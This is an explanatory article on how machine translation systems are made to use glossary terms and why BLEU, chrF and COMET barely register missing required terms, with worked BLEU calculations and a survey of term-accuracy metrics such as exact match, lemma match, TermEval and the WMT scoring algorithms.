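# Measuring whether a text generator uses the terms it was told to use, and why BLEU does not show it

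## Required terms and how systems are made to use them

In machine translation and other text generation, a required term is a word or phrase that the user says must appear in the output. It is usually the translation of a particular source term, and the user supplies a list of such pairs, called a glossary. Translators call a large glossary maintained over years a termbase. Other tasks can have required terms too, such as keywords that a caption must contain, but researchers have studied them longest in translation, and most of the evidence comes from there.

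### Why users supply terms

Translation companies often receive a list of terms along with the text, because the client wants the translation to match its earlier documents and the conventions of its field (ibn Alam, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2021, *On the Evaluation of Machine Translation for Terminology Consistency*). Sometimes general skill in the language will not produce the right word. The film *Jaws* is called *Lo Squalo* ("the shark") in Italy, and *Training Neural Machine Translation To Apply Terminology Constraints* (Dinu, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) uses this pair as its example of a glossary entry. In other cases a correct translation is not the term readers use. Spanish-speaking programmers say *pull request* for a proposal to merge code, because their tools and manuals use the English term. A general translation system may instead produce *solicitud de extracción*, which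 is understandable but does not match the term in their software (Liao and Melero, 2026, *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*).

Glossaries are also quick to make. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Facebook built lists of more than 300 terms each in over 100 languages within two weeks. Translating the roughly 3,000 sentences of TICO-19, a collection of texts about the disease, into 35 languages took seven to eight months, according to ibn Alam and colleagues.

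A wrong term can be expensive. *Multi-Agent Orchestration for Terminology-Constrained Machine Translation in Industrial Localization* (Di Rosa, 2026) describes a commercial system for clients in fields such as law, finance and software, and warns that one mistranslated term can breach a contract and lose the client's trust. In medicine the harm can be physical. Between May 2006 and March 2007, surgeons at a German hospital implanted knee prostheses without cement in 47 patients, although the part was meant for use with cement only. The English label on the package read "non-modular cemented", which hospital staff took to mean "non-cemented". By the time *Errors in handling and manufacturing of orthopaedic implants* (Fakler, Robinson and colleagues, 2007) described the case, 30 of the patients had had a second operation and four more were waiting for one. The mistake was made by people, not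 a machine, and the label was only one of several causes. A representative of the manufacturer attended the operations, and nobody in the room noticed that the cemented and uncemented versions have different surfaces. But the staff's version of the label was fluent, so a reader who had only the German would have had no reason to doubt it.

### References and scores

Most automatic evaluation needs a reference, which is a human translation of the same source text. The evaluator compares the system's output with the reference and scores how similar they are. A sentence-level score covers one sentence, and a corpus-level score covers a whole test set. The best-known score is BLEU, which depends on how many short word sequences in the output also occur in the reference.

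A corpus-level score is not always the average of the sentence scores. Suppose the score is the share of output words that match the reference, and the test set has two sentences. All four words match in the first sentence, and 18 of 36 match in the second. The sentence scores are 100% and 50%, which average 75%, but the pooled score is 22 words out of 40, or 55%. In *Evaluating Terminology Translation Methods*, Salmenkivi-Friberg, Hauhio and Nieminen (2026) noticed a similar discrepancy in chrF2, a score that compares sequences of characters: the standard software's figure for several sentences did not seem to be the mean of their individual scores. A corpus-level score also doesn't show which sentences or words were wrong.

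A reference also doesn't always contain every required term. WMT (2026), the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, held a public comparison of systems that translate with a glossary. In the results that Liao and Melero report, the human reference scored 96.4% on the count of required terms, and 93.6% for English into Polish. The human translation either lacked some of the glossary's terms or used them in forms that the automatic count did not recognise.

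### Forcing, annotating and prompting

To apply a glossary, a system first needs the glossary's source terms to be found in the input and their translations looked up. Salmenkivi-Friberg and colleagues observe that studies often take this step for granted, although a wrong match produces a wrong requirement. Hard methods then force the required terms into the output, while soft methods show them to the system but let it alter or ignore them.

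Constrained beam search is the main hard method. A translation model writes from left to right, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Ordinary beam search keeps several of the most probable partial sentences at each step, called the beam, instead of only the best one. Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, keep separate beams for partial sentences that contain none of the required tokens, one of them, two of them and so on. At each step a partial sentence can grow by a token from the model's own predictions, the first token of a required phrase, or the next token of a required phrase it has already started. The algorithm returns the most probable finished sentence that contains every required token, so the model's probabilities determine where each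 term goes. This avoids a problem with simply forbidding the model to stop until a required word has appeared, since a model that gives the word a low probability might then run on without end.

All these beams slow down translation. Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, reduced the slowdown by dividing one beam of fixed size among the groups, but Dinu and colleagues still measured 0.68 seconds per translation with this method, against 0.19 without constraints. Papay and Klinger (2026), in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, found that grid beam search also leaves rare words until late in the sentence, because partial sentences that start with easy, common words tend to crowd out those that start with rare ones.

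Annotating the source sentence is a soft method. Dinu and colleagues write the target term into the source text, either after the source term or in its place. For example, their English-to-German model receives "All alternates Stellvertreter shall be elected" or "All Stellvertreter shall be elected", with a parallel row of numbers marking each word as ordinary, a source term or a target term. During training they insert a term only where the reference also contains it, so the model learns to copy inserted terms into its output, including terms it never met in training. Leaving the source term in place makes the requirement weaker, since the model can still translate that word in its own way. *CUNI systems for WMT21* (2021) uses a simpler format, appending entries such as *fever* → *fièvre* to the source sentence after a separator.

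Glossaries normally hold dictionary forms, or lemmas, but in a language with many endings a sentence may need a different form. The Latvian for "engine" is *dzinējs*, but "in the engine" is *dzinējā*. In *Facilitating Terminology Translation with Target Lemma Annotations*, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2021) train a model on source sentences annotated with the lemmas of target words. The target sentences keep their natural endings, so the model learns to inflect the term as well as copy it.

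With a large language model, the user can put the glossary in the prompt and ask the model to follow it. This method is also soft, because it relies on the model to understand and follow the instruction. Papay and Klinger consider prompting adequate when the model understands language well, the instruction is easy to follow and some chance of failure is acceptable. Small changes in the prompt can matter a good deal. Di Rosa found that stricter wording about the glossary raised the share of required terms that appeared in the output from 93.9% to 97.5%, while listing the terms for a whole batch of sentences, instead of for each sentence, cut it to 71.5%.

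Developers also train models to use required terms. Liao and Melero noticed that in many training examples the glossary term is what the model would have written anyway, so the model learns nothing from them about following a glossary. With the same amount of training data, their model produced 78.7% of the required terms when the terminology data contained only such examples, and 89.9% when every example required a term the model would not have chosen. A model can also learn to copy whatever the list contains. For half the documents in its terminology training data, *North Small Translate* (2026) therefore added glossary entries for words that were related to the text but did not occur in it.

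Dinu and colleagues compared forcing a term with suggesting it in English–German translation. With terms from Wiktionary, constrained beam search, which forces the term, produced the required translation 99.5% of the time. Systems that only saw the term annotated in the source did so 90.7% or 93.4% of the time, depending on the style of annotation. Forcing can still fail when the search is too narrow. On terms from IATE, the European Union's term database, constrained search reached only 82% with a beam of five and needed a beam of 20 to reach 99%. Forcing a term can also make the sentence worse. One entry paired *arrest* with the noun *Festnahme*. The constrained system translated "to arrest" with the verb *festzunehmen* and also inserted the noun, giving *Festnahme festzunehmen*, roughly "arrest to arrest". The annotated system used only the verb, which is better German, but a strict check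 for *Festnahme* would mark it as a failure.

### Two meanings of "required"

Whether the missing *Festnahme* is a fault depends on what the user meant by supplying it. Sometimes the glossary term is mandatory, as when a company protects a trademark or a manual must call a valve by one name throughout, and any other term is an error. *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (Dahan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives trademark, safety and usability as reasons for such strictness. The scoring instructions in *IFMTBench* (2026), a test of how well translation systems follow instructions, fit this case. A translation gets 1 or 0 for glossary use, and it gets 0 for an unauthorised synonym, a generic dictionary translation, an omission, or a sentence made ungrammatical by the forced term. Natural plurals and verb endings are allowed.

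In other settings, software matches the input against a large termbase and passes on whatever it finds, so nobody has chosen the terms for this particular text and some do not fit. Salmenkivi-Friberg and colleagues worked with a Finnish government glossary written for human translators, where one English entry is "presenting official of the Government". In a sentence that has already mentioned the government, "presenting official" is enough, and forcing in the full phrase makes the translation repetitive. Termbases from paying clients have similar problems, including duplicates, conflicting entries and entries from the wrong field, so Di Rosa's system filters them before use. Terminology standards grade terms from preferred to merely admitted, and *TermJudge* (2026), which proposes a metric for terms in whole documents, treats requiring a single fixed form as justified only when the glossary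 is meant to prescribe one.

When required terms are matched automatically from a termbase, a system may therefore be right to leave one out. The choice of method also depends on how the terms were selected. A user who has picked them by hand may want a hard method, and can change the list if the result reads badly. With automatic matching, a soft method is useful because it can ignore an entry. In the English–Finnish comparison by Salmenkivi-Friberg and colleagues, which relied mostly on real termbases, human judges preferred the output of soft methods.

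### One sentence, two translations

ibn Alam and colleagues illustrate the measuring problem with an English sentence from TICO-19 and two machine translations into Spanish. The sentence is about a 2012 study of patients with MERS-CoV, a relative of the virus that causes COVID-19. It says that they "also had fever (98%), dry cough (47%), and dyspnea (55%)" as their main symptoms. Four glossary entries apply:

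| English | Required Spanish |
|---|---|
| fever | fiebre |
| cough | tos |
| dry cough | tos seca |
| symptom | síntoma |

The entry for *cough* is contained in the entry for *dry cough*, so a single Spanish phrase can satisfy both. *Dyspnea* is a medical word but has no entry, so no particular translation of it is required.

Output 1 contains all four required terms. It gives *fiebre (98%), tos seca (47%) y disnea (55%)* and ends with *síntomas*, the plural of the glossary form. Output 2 is identical except that it has *tos* instead of *tos seca*. It therefore misses one required term and changes the medical claim, since the 47% now refers to patients with any kind of cough. The human reference also has *tos seca*, but it differs from both outputs in several harmless ways. For example, it opens with *De manera comparable* instead of *Comparablemente*. A comparison that gives every word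 equal weight will therefore find more differences in the harmless wording than in the missing *seca*.

According to ibn Alam and colleagues, an evaluation should distinguish good translations that use the required terms, good translations that do not, poor translations that do, and poor translations that do not. Output 1 is good and has its required terms, while Output 2 reads just as well but lacks one. Broken Spanish with *fiebre*, *tos seca* and *síntomas* added at the end would be a poor translation containing every term, and a count of terms alone would rank it above Output 2.

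Anyone measuring term use can ask whether the term appears in the output, whether it is in the right place, whether a human reader would call it correct, and whether the system uses it consistently over a longer text. They can also ask whether supplying the term helped, because the English–German system of Dinu and colleagues already produced about three in four of the required terms without a glossary.

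## Why BLEU barely registers a missing term

In 2021 most research on glossary methods still relied on BLEU, or a similar score for the whole output, to decide whether a method worked. ibn Alam and colleagues objected that such scores measure general quality and don't show whether the system used its terms. Their two Spanish translations are a good test of this because Output 2 differs from Output 1 only in lacking *seca*, and the sentence is short enough to score by hand.

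### Scoring one sentence

BLEU is based on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one, as its designers, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), explain in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*. It measures closeness by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words.

Output 1 has 30 words if it is split at the spaces that ibn Alam and colleagues print, counting punctuation marks and items like *(98%)* as words. Of these, 25 also occur in the reference, so the precision for single words, p₁, is 25/30. The other five are *Comparablemente*, *realizado*, *en*, *mostró* and *sus*. For runs of two, three and four words, the matches are 21 out of 29, 18 out of 28 and 15 out of 27.

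BLEU counts a run of words as a match only as many times as it occurs in the reference, a rule known as clipping. The reference contains *fiebre* once, so an output that repeated the word ten times would have one match and nine failures. If there are several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them.

The evaluator pools the counts from every sentence in the test set to get four precisions, p₁ to p₄, then takes their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product. A geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so halving p₄ from 0.20 to 0.10 lowers the score as much as halving p₁ from 0.70 to 0.35. Matches on long runs of words are scarcer than matches on single words, so each one affects the score more.

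Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since a system that wrote only *fiebre* would get 100% on single words. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP. Let c be the number of words in all the outputs together and r the number in the references. BP is 1 if c is at least as large as r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c is smaller. Because the penalty uses the totals, a slightly long sentence can make up for a slightly short one. The whole formula is:

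BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. Output 1 is exactly as long as the reference and scores 68.1. Output 2 is one word shorter, which gives it a brevity penalty of 0.966, and it scores 58.2.

Ten points is a large loss, so BLEU does register the missing word in this sentence. *Seca* is in the middle of 17 consecutive words that match the reference, so omitting it loses one single-word match and nine matches of two to four words. But suppose a third system kept *tos seca* and wrote *presentaban* ("presented with") where the reference has *tenían* ("had"). The medical claim is the same, and a doctor might well prefer that verb, but this translation also scores 58.2.

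### Scoring a thousand sentences

Real test sets have hundreds or thousands of sentences, which makes the loss smaller. Suppose a system outputs 1,000 sentences of 25 words, each with one required single-word term. The 1-gram to 4-gram precisions are 0.70, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20, and the output is as long as the reference, so BP is 1. The product of the precisions is 0.0189, its fourth root is 0.371, and BLEU is 37.1.

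Now the system replaces the term in some sentences with a word that the reference does not contain. Each replacement loses one matching word. The term also belonged to two runs of two words, three runs of three and four runs of four, but many of those runs did not match anyway, because a neighbouring word already differed from the reference. A run can match only if the term in it matches. Among runs of two words whose first word matches, the share that match completely is therefore 0.45/0.70, or 64%. If the words around the terms behave like the rest of the text, each replacement loses on average:

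- 2 × 0.45/0.70 = 1.29 matching runs of two words
- 3 × 0.30/0.70 = 1.29 matching runs of three words
- 4 × 0.20/0.70 = 1.14 matching runs of four words

A 25-word sentence has 24 runs of two words, 23 of three and 22 of four, which gives the following totals for the test set.

| | Total in output | Matches, every term right | Matches, term wrong in 100 sentences | Matches, term wrong in all 1,000 |
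|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 25,000 | 17,500 | 17,400 | 16,500 |
| Runs of two | 24,000 | 10,800 | 10,671 | 9,514 |
| Runs of three | 23,000 | 6,900 | 6,771 | 5,614 |
| Runs of four | 22,000 | 4,400 | 4,286 | 3,257 |
| **BLEU** | | **37.1** | **36.5** | **31.2** |

A system that gets the term wrong in one sentence out of ten loses about 0.6 BLEU points, and one that gets it wrong every time loses about six. A reader who saw only the second system's score of 31.2 would probably take it for a somewhat weaker translator and would not know that it had ignored the whole glossary.

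The calculation assumes that every term matched the reference at the start, that the replacement word matches nothing, that there is only one reference, and that the term is never within three words of either end of the sentence, where it would belong to fewer runs. The result depends most on whether the words around a term match the reference. If the words next to it never matched, each replacement would remove one single-word match and no matches of longer runs. BLEU would then be 37.0 with one term in ten wrong and 36.5 with all of them wrong. If the three words on either side always matched, as they do around *seca*, the scores would be 35.6 and 16.5. So a system that ignores the entire glossary can lose many points if the rest of its wording follows the reference closely. A system that misses a tenth of its terms loses at most about a point and a half, whether or not the neighbouring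 words match.

### Where the loss goes

The loss is small mainly because BLEU gives every word the same weight. The term is one word in 25, and missing it lowers the score by the same amount as missing an article or a comma in the same position would. A three-word term counts for more, but only because it is longer.

The penalty also doesn't depend on what the system wrote instead. If a label should read "cemented", the output loses one word match whether the system writes a loose synonym or "uncemented", which could mislead a surgeon. BLEU also penalizes a synonym the client has forbidden no more than a harmless rewording, as in the example of the two Spanish verbs.

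BLEU pools the counts, so it is 36.5 whether the system missed 100 different terms once each or got one client's trademark wrong 100 times. One wrong term in the 1,000 sentences lowers the score by about 0.006, although in a contract that term may be the only thing the client cares about.

Better wording elsewhere can also hide the loss completely. In the example, 7,500 of the output's 25,000 words do not match the reference. If a new version of the system matched the reference in 100 of those places, about one in 75, the gain would cancel the 100 missing terms. Training a model to follow a glossary is likely to change its other wording too, and BLEU shows only the combined effect.

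In the same paper, Papineni and colleagues tested a second score, meant for names. Annotators marked the names in the reference, and a program checked whether each one appeared in the output, ignoring capitals, accents and possessive endings. Papineni and colleagues wrote that neither score could be expected to track different qualities of a translation unless those qualities rise and fall together. The name score is a close forerunner of today's term counts and shared one of their problems, because a missed name was not always a mistake. Professional translators agreed on names only about 80% of the time when translating from Romance languages and about 60% from Arabic and Chinese.

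### Two tests on real systems

ibn Alam and colleagues looked for the same effect in the systems that companies and universities had entered in WMT's 2020 competition. The systems had translated the TICO-19 texts about COVID-19, and the researchers counted afterwards how many of the glossary's terms appeared in each output. They call this share term accuracy. Nobody had given the entrants the glossary, so a low figure does not mean that a system disobeyed an instruction. It does allow a check on whether BLEU would have revealed which systems used the terms.

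For English into Khmer, it would not have done so:

| System | BLEU | Term accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| online-b | 35.5 | 39% |
| online-z | 20.8 | 24% |
| OPPO | 19.9 | 14% |
| Huoshan_Translate | 19.6 | 66% |
| Online-G | 14.3 | 2% |

online-b leads Huoshan_Translate by 16 BLEU points, and ibn Alam and colleagues take it to be the better translator in general. Yet Huoshan_Translate produced the glossary's terms far more often. Someone who needed a Khmer translation with those terms in it, and who chose by BLEU, would have picked the wrong system. OPPO and Huoshan_Translate make an even starker pair. Their BLEU scores are 0.3 apart, a difference nobody would act on, while their term accuracies are 52 points apart. Online-G's 2% is so low that something besides vocabulary, such as a different spelling convention, may lie behind it.

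Systems can differ in many ways at once, so comparing two versions of one system is a cleaner test. Bergmanis and Pinnis train models to inflect terms whose dictionary forms are written into the source sentence. They supplied outputs from their systems with and without this training, and ibn Alam and colleagues scored the outputs on BLEU and on term use.

| English into | BLEU, ordinary training | BLEU, term annotations | Term accuracy, ordinary training | Term accuracy, term annotations |
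|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 22.4 | 29.2 | 34% | 89% |
| Estonian | 15.5 | 17.0 | 46% | 76% |
| Lithuanian | 23.3 | 27.9 | 57% | 88% |
| Latvian | 28.8 | 27.1 | 59% | 85% |

In Latvian, term accuracy rose by 26 points while BLEU fell by 1.7, so a developer who saw only the BLEU scores would have rejected the version that followed the glossary. Term accuracy rose by between 26 and 31 points in Estonian and Lithuanian too, but BLEU rose by only 1.5 and 4.6. In the 25-word example, correcting the term in 30% of the sentences adds about 1.7 points to BLEU. Other changes that training makes to the wording can easily outweigh a gain of that size, and this seems to have happened in Latvian.

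### When BLEU and term accuracy rise together

BLEU does reward the use of required terms. The reference contains most of them, so a system that uses them gains matches, and in three of the four languages in the table above, BLEU rises along with term accuracy. The question is whether this connection is strong enough to use BLEU in place of a term count.

ibn Alam and colleagues measured it with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same systems. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Between BLEU and term accuracy it was 0.81 for the eight systems that translated English into Russian and 0.86 for the eight that translated into Chinese. For the 14 English–Tamil systems it was only 0.42, which was not statistically significant. They gave no figures for Khmer and Pashto, where there were five and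 four systems and the results were even less certain.

The Russian and Chinese figures look high for a score that gives terms so little weight. This is probably because good systems get most words right, including the terms, so both scores follow general quality. BLEU can therefore help separate strong systems from weak ones, but it is much less useful for the more common decision between systems of similar quality. Among the Russian systems, Online-G came second on BLEU with 33.8 and PROMT_NMT third with 32.9, but PROMT_NMT produced 88% of the terms and Online-G 81%. In Tamil, the University of Groningen's system came eleventh on BLEU and second on terms.

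BLEU and term accuracy can rise together. In *Bridging the Terminology Gap*, Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, to translate documents for staff at an international company. The training data included sentences a language model had written around the company's own terms, and a later training stage rewarded Qwen3-8B for each term it got right. Term accuracy rose from 44.6% to 94.0%, and BLEU rose from 30.0 to 41.8.

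This is the strongest case for BLEU among these examples, and part of the gain must come from the terms themselves. But in the 25-word example, a rise of that size in term accuracy adds only about three points to BLEU, and here BLEU rose by almost twelve. The sentences here may contain more terms or longer ones. The training also included millions of ordinary translations, chosen for quality, and text from the company's field, so the model's other wording probably moved closer to the references too. Among the untrained models in the same comparison, BLEU and term accuracy were only loosely related. Qwen3-Max and LongCat-8B both produced about 39% or 40% of the terms, with BLEU scores of 29.3 and 21.2. Qwen2.5-7B and the untrained Qwen3-8B had almost the same BLEU, 29.9 and 30.0, but differed by more than five points on terms.

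### chrF and COMET

WMT's 2026 terminology task lists BLEU, chrF and COMET as measures of overall quality, and scores the terms separately.

chrF compares runs of characters instead of runs of words, normally from one to six characters long. It combines precision, P, the share of the output's character runs that also occur in the reference, with recall, R, the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the output:

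chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The parameter β sets how much recall matters relative to precision. In chrF2, the usual version, β is 2, so recall counts for more. A variant called chrF++ adds single words and word pairs to the character runs.

chrF suits languages with many endings. The two Latvian forms of "engine", *dzinējs* and *dzinējā*, share six of their seven letters, so a term with the wrong ending gets most of the credit in chrF and none in a BLEU word match. But the same leniency applies to errors. "Uncemented" contains every character run in "cemented", so the dangerous mistake on a label loses nothing on recall within that word and only a little on precision. A long technical term has more characters than a short word and therefore counts for more, which helps a little, though chrF still has no way of marking a word as required.

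Unlike BLEU, COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *COMET* and reported that it agreed with human judgements better than BLEU did. A pretrained multilingual model first turns every token of the source sentence, the output and the reference into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. COMET averages the vectors in each text to get one vector for the source (s), one for the output (h) and one for the reference (r). It then multiplies h by s and by r, number by number, and takes the differences |h − s| and |h − r|. A small network turns these four results, together with h and r, into a score. One version learned from about 12,000 translated customer-support messages in which annotators had marked the errors and their severity.

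The averaging step may be one reason a single term has little effect. A word in a 25-word sentence contributes about a twenty-fifth of the average, although it also influences the vectors of its neighbours. More important, the score depends on meaning. *Solicitud de extracción* and *pull request* mean the same thing, so a score that works as intended should be nearly the same for both, and a client whose glossary requires *pull request* will see no warning. Dahan and colleagues note that neural scores rarely penalise an acceptable variant of a term, and for the same reason can't be used to find inconsistent terms.

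Learned metrics such as COMET are also sometimes insensitive to changes of meaning. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) had translation systems for English and German generate many candidates for each sentence and used COMET to choose among them, which exposes errors that COMET tends to score too leniently. They found that COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names, and that further training on artificial examples did not fully remove the weakness. Like a required term, a number or name is a small part of a sentence but carries much of what the reader needs.

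Results from 2026 suggest that the problem persists with newer scores and newer systems. In *TermJudge*, four language models translated English texts on language technology into French, with and without glossary terms in the prompt. The glossary raised the share of term occurrences with the expected translation from 72% to 79% in research papers and from 68% to 79% in conference talks. The researchers also scored every translation with CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference, and compared each run with a glossary to each run without one. The run without a glossary scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons for the papers and 11 of 16 for the talks.

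The company model that Wei and colleagues trained gives a similar result. When its term accuracy rose by 49 points, its CometKiwi score rose by 1.6, from 80.8 to 82.4. Its score on GEMBA, in which a large language model rates each translation from 0 to 100, went from 95.50 to 95.55. Its score on the reference-based version of xCOMET, a later member of the COMET family, rose more, from 84.8 to 91.4. When the reference contains the company's terms, xCOMET can compare the translation with them, which CometKiwi cannot do because it uses no reference.

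Even with a reference, xCOMET can rank systems quite differently from a term count. *HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 current systems on 10,000 pairs of Chinese and English sentences from 12 fields, in both directions. Hy-MT2-7B, a specialised translation model, scored 71.4 on xCOMET, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.3. But Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 64.5% of the expected terms, the most of any system, while Hy-MT2-7B produced only 43.6%. These percentages understate how well the systems handled the terms, because the systems received no glossary and an acceptable synonym counted as a miss. Quality scores and term accuracy also ranked fields differently. Education texts had a higher average GEMBA score than science and technology texts (90.3 against 87.7) but lower term accuracy (49.5% against 66.1%, the highest of any field). Li and colleagues attribute the high term accuracy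 in science and technology to the stable standard names that technical concepts tend to have.

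## Counting whether the required term appears

BLEU spreads the loss from a missing term over every word in the test set. Counting only the required terms avoids this. The simplest such count is exact-match accuracy, which is the term accuracy in the tables above:

accuracy = source terms whose required translation appears in the output ÷ source terms in the test set

On the TICO-19 sentence about MERS, Output 1 scores 4/4 (100%), and Output 2, which lacks *tos seca*, scores 3/4 (75%). The translation with *presentaban* in place of *tenían* has the same BLEU score as Output 2, but its term accuracy is 100% because no glossary entry covers that verb.

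ibn Alam and colleagues count the nested entries *cough* and *dry cough* separately, so *tos seca* earns two matches and *tos* alone earns one. A system that dropped the cough altogether would lose two of its four matches for a single omission. Scansani and Dugast, in *Glossary functionality in commercial machine translation* (2021), avoid the double count by taking the longest entry first and ignoring any shorter one inside it. The sentence then has three terms, and Output 2 scores 2/3, or 67%. Either rule is defensible, but nobody should compare a score from one with a score from the other.

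The count also needs a rule for repeated terms. If "fever" occurs twice in a source sentence, ibn Alam and colleagues do not let one *fiebre* in the output match both.

Exact match gives Output 2 a score of zero for *tos seca*, although the output contains half the phrase. Partial-match accuracy, which ibn Alam and colleagues describe in an appendix, scores each term by the share of its words that appear in the output. Output 2 then gets 1/2 for *tos seca* and 3.5/4, or 87.5%, overall. That seems generous, since the missing *seca* is the only word that distinguishes the two symptoms. Common words cause a worse problem. The glossary translates "1918 flu" as *la gripe de 1918*, and most reasonably long Spanish sentences contain *la* and *de*, so an output that never mentions the flu could still get 2/4 for it. Giving such words less weight would help, but ibn Alam and colleagues point out that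 the information needed to do this is not widely available for all languages.

### Inflected forms

Output 1 scores 100% only if *síntomas* counts as a match for the glossary's *síntoma*. A program that compared whole words with the glossary form would reject the plural, lowering the score to 75%.

The form a sentence needs can differ from the glossary's by more than an added letter, as with the Latvian word for "engine". German *Krankenhaus* ("hospital") becomes *Krankenhäusern* in the phrase for "in hospitals". In the TICO-19 texts, ibn Alam and colleagues found 1,652 Russian term matches by looking for the glossary form and another 1,395 after reducing words to their lemmas. Checking for glossary forms alone would have missed 46% of the Russian matches and 18% of the French ones.

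One way around this is to search for the term as a string of letters instead of a whole word. This search finds *síntoma* in *síntomas*, but it also finds *tos* in *datos* ("data") and *estos* ("these").

Fuzzy matching is a looser version of the same idea. Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) used it in *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* to find terms in software documentation. Their program finds the stretch of text most similar to the term and accepts it if the similarity is at least 95%. Similarity is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the combined length of the two strings, and a changed letter adds 2 to the distance. One changed letter in a term of n letters therefore gives a similarity of 1 − 1/n, which reaches 95% only when the term has at least 20 letters. *Krankenhaus* has 11, so the program would not recognise it in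 *Krankenhäusern*. Extra letters before or after the term do not lower the similarity, and the researchers mention that *transfer* matches inside the verb *transferieren*. When one match lies inside another, as *Überführung* does in the longer term *Warenüberführung*, they keep the longer one.

Lemma matching works better when inflection changes a word's letters. A program called a lemmatiser reduces the words in the output and the required term to their dictionary forms, and the evaluator compares the results. For example, *Krankenhäusern* becomes *Krankenhaus*. *Tos seca* becomes *tos seco* in both the output and the required term, because dictionaries list the adjective in the masculine.

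Scansani and Dugast scored the glossary features of four commercial translation providers by exact match and by lemma match. An exact match had to have the same form and capital letters as the glossary term, while a lemma match compared lemmas and ignored capitals. From German into English, Provider 3 had the lowest exact-match score of any glossary run, 78.1%, and the highest lemma score, 98.4%. It was the only provider that adapted the inserted term to the sentence, which lowered its exact-match score.

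From English into French, Provider 1's score fell instead, from 95.2% with exact matching to 77.7% with lemma matching. Lemma matching is more lenient, but it also enlarges the denominator by counting source terms in inflected or differently capitalised forms, which the exact search had skipped. Provider 1 applies the glossary only to source terms in the exact form listed, so it missed these occurrences.

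### Accepted forms, false misses and false hits

An evaluator can also list the acceptable forms by hand. Haque, Hasanuzzaman and Way did this in *TermEval* (2019) for Indian court judgments in English and Hindi. They marked 3,064 term pairs in 1,270 sentences and listed alternatives for 2,709 of the Hindi terms, with an average of 8.4 each. The TermEval score is the share of terms for which the sentence's translation contains the reference term or a listed alternative.

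Searching only within the same sentence corrects a fault that Haque and colleagues saw in an earlier measure, the term hit rate of Farajian and colleagues (2018). According to Haque and colleagues, a term that the system translated wrongly in one sentence could count as a hit because the required word appeared in the translation of another.

TermEval counted 2,610 terms as correct for one English–Hindi system, but 703 of those matched only a listed alternative. Without the lists of alternatives, the system would have scored 62% instead of 85%. *CoTERM* (2026) describes a more recent metric that also allows several reference translations and adds consistency to the score.

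Haque and colleagues then had a Hindi speaker judge every term in the output of four systems. The evaluator accepted 10,951 term translations, of which TermEval marked 578 (5%) as wrong, and rejected 1,305, of which TermEval marked only 11 as correct. TermEval's score was too low for every system, but by different amounts. From Hindi into English, an older statistical system scored slightly higher than a neural one on TermEval (83.4% against 82.9%), but the neural system scored higher in the human judgments (88.4% against 87.0%).

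About two-thirds of the false misses came from forms missing from the lists, such as "witnesses" where the reference had "witness". Lemma matching would have caught that one, but not a system's correct translation of a Hindi term as "it was alleged by the respondent" where the reference had "allegation". The lemma of "alleged" is the verb "allege", so the program would still report the term as missing.

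False hits also occur with lemma matching. The Hindi word *shikaar* can mean "victim" or "hunt". One system translated "victim" as *shikaar*, which matches the reference exactly, but the word meant "hunt" in the sentence it produced. Lemma matching also adds another kind of false hit, because it ignores endings and so counts a term with the wrong case ending as a success. Bergmanis and Pinnis acknowledge that their lemma-based score does not show whether the system inflected the term correctly.

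### The two WMT algorithms

*Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (Semenov, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored systems with one algorithm for sentences and another for whole documents. Both algorithms search for the term as written in the glossary, then compare lowercased lemmas, and keep the higher of the two results.

The sentences came from English software documentation, and each had its own glossary, usually of one or two entries. One sentence required *Verbrauchsmodell* for "consumption model". For each entry, the program checks whether the source term occurs in the sentence and, if so, whether the required translation occurs in the output. The score is the number of successes divided by the number of source terms found. The check ignores repetitions, so if a source sentence contained "consumption model" three times, an output with a single *Verbrauchsmodell* would pass.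 The organisers considered this acceptable because a term usually occurs once in a sentence.

In a document the same term may occur many times. The WMT documents were chapters from the annual reports of Hong Kong's monetary authority, in Chinese and English, with up to 2,000 English words each and a glossary of up to 1,000 entries. For each glossary term that occurs in the source, the program counts its occurrences, S. It then counts the occurrences of the required translation in the output, T, and calculates:

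term score = min(1, T/S)

Document accuracy is the average of these scores over all terms in all documents. When a Chinese term has several acceptable English translations, such as a full name and an acronym, T is the total for all of them.

The program compares totals, so it does not check which source occurrence each translation belongs to. Suppose the glossary requires *Überdruckventil* for "relief valve", and a system translates part of a manual like this:

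| English | German output |
|---|---|
| Check the relief valve before you start the pump. | Prüfen Sie das Überdruckventil, bevor Sie die Pumpe starten. |
| The relief valve is behind the filter. | Das Überdruckventil befindet sich hinter dem Filter. |
| If the relief valve leaks, replace it. | Wenn der Absperrhahn undicht ist, ersetzen Sie das Überdruckventil. |

"Relief valve" occurs three times in the English and *Überdruckventil* three times in the German, so the term scores 3/3. But the last German sentence means that the technician should replace the relief valve if the stopcock leaks. The system translated the third "relief valve" as "stopcock", then used *Überdruckventil* where the English has only "it". The sentence-level check would also miss the mistake, because the last German sentence contains *Überdruckventil*.

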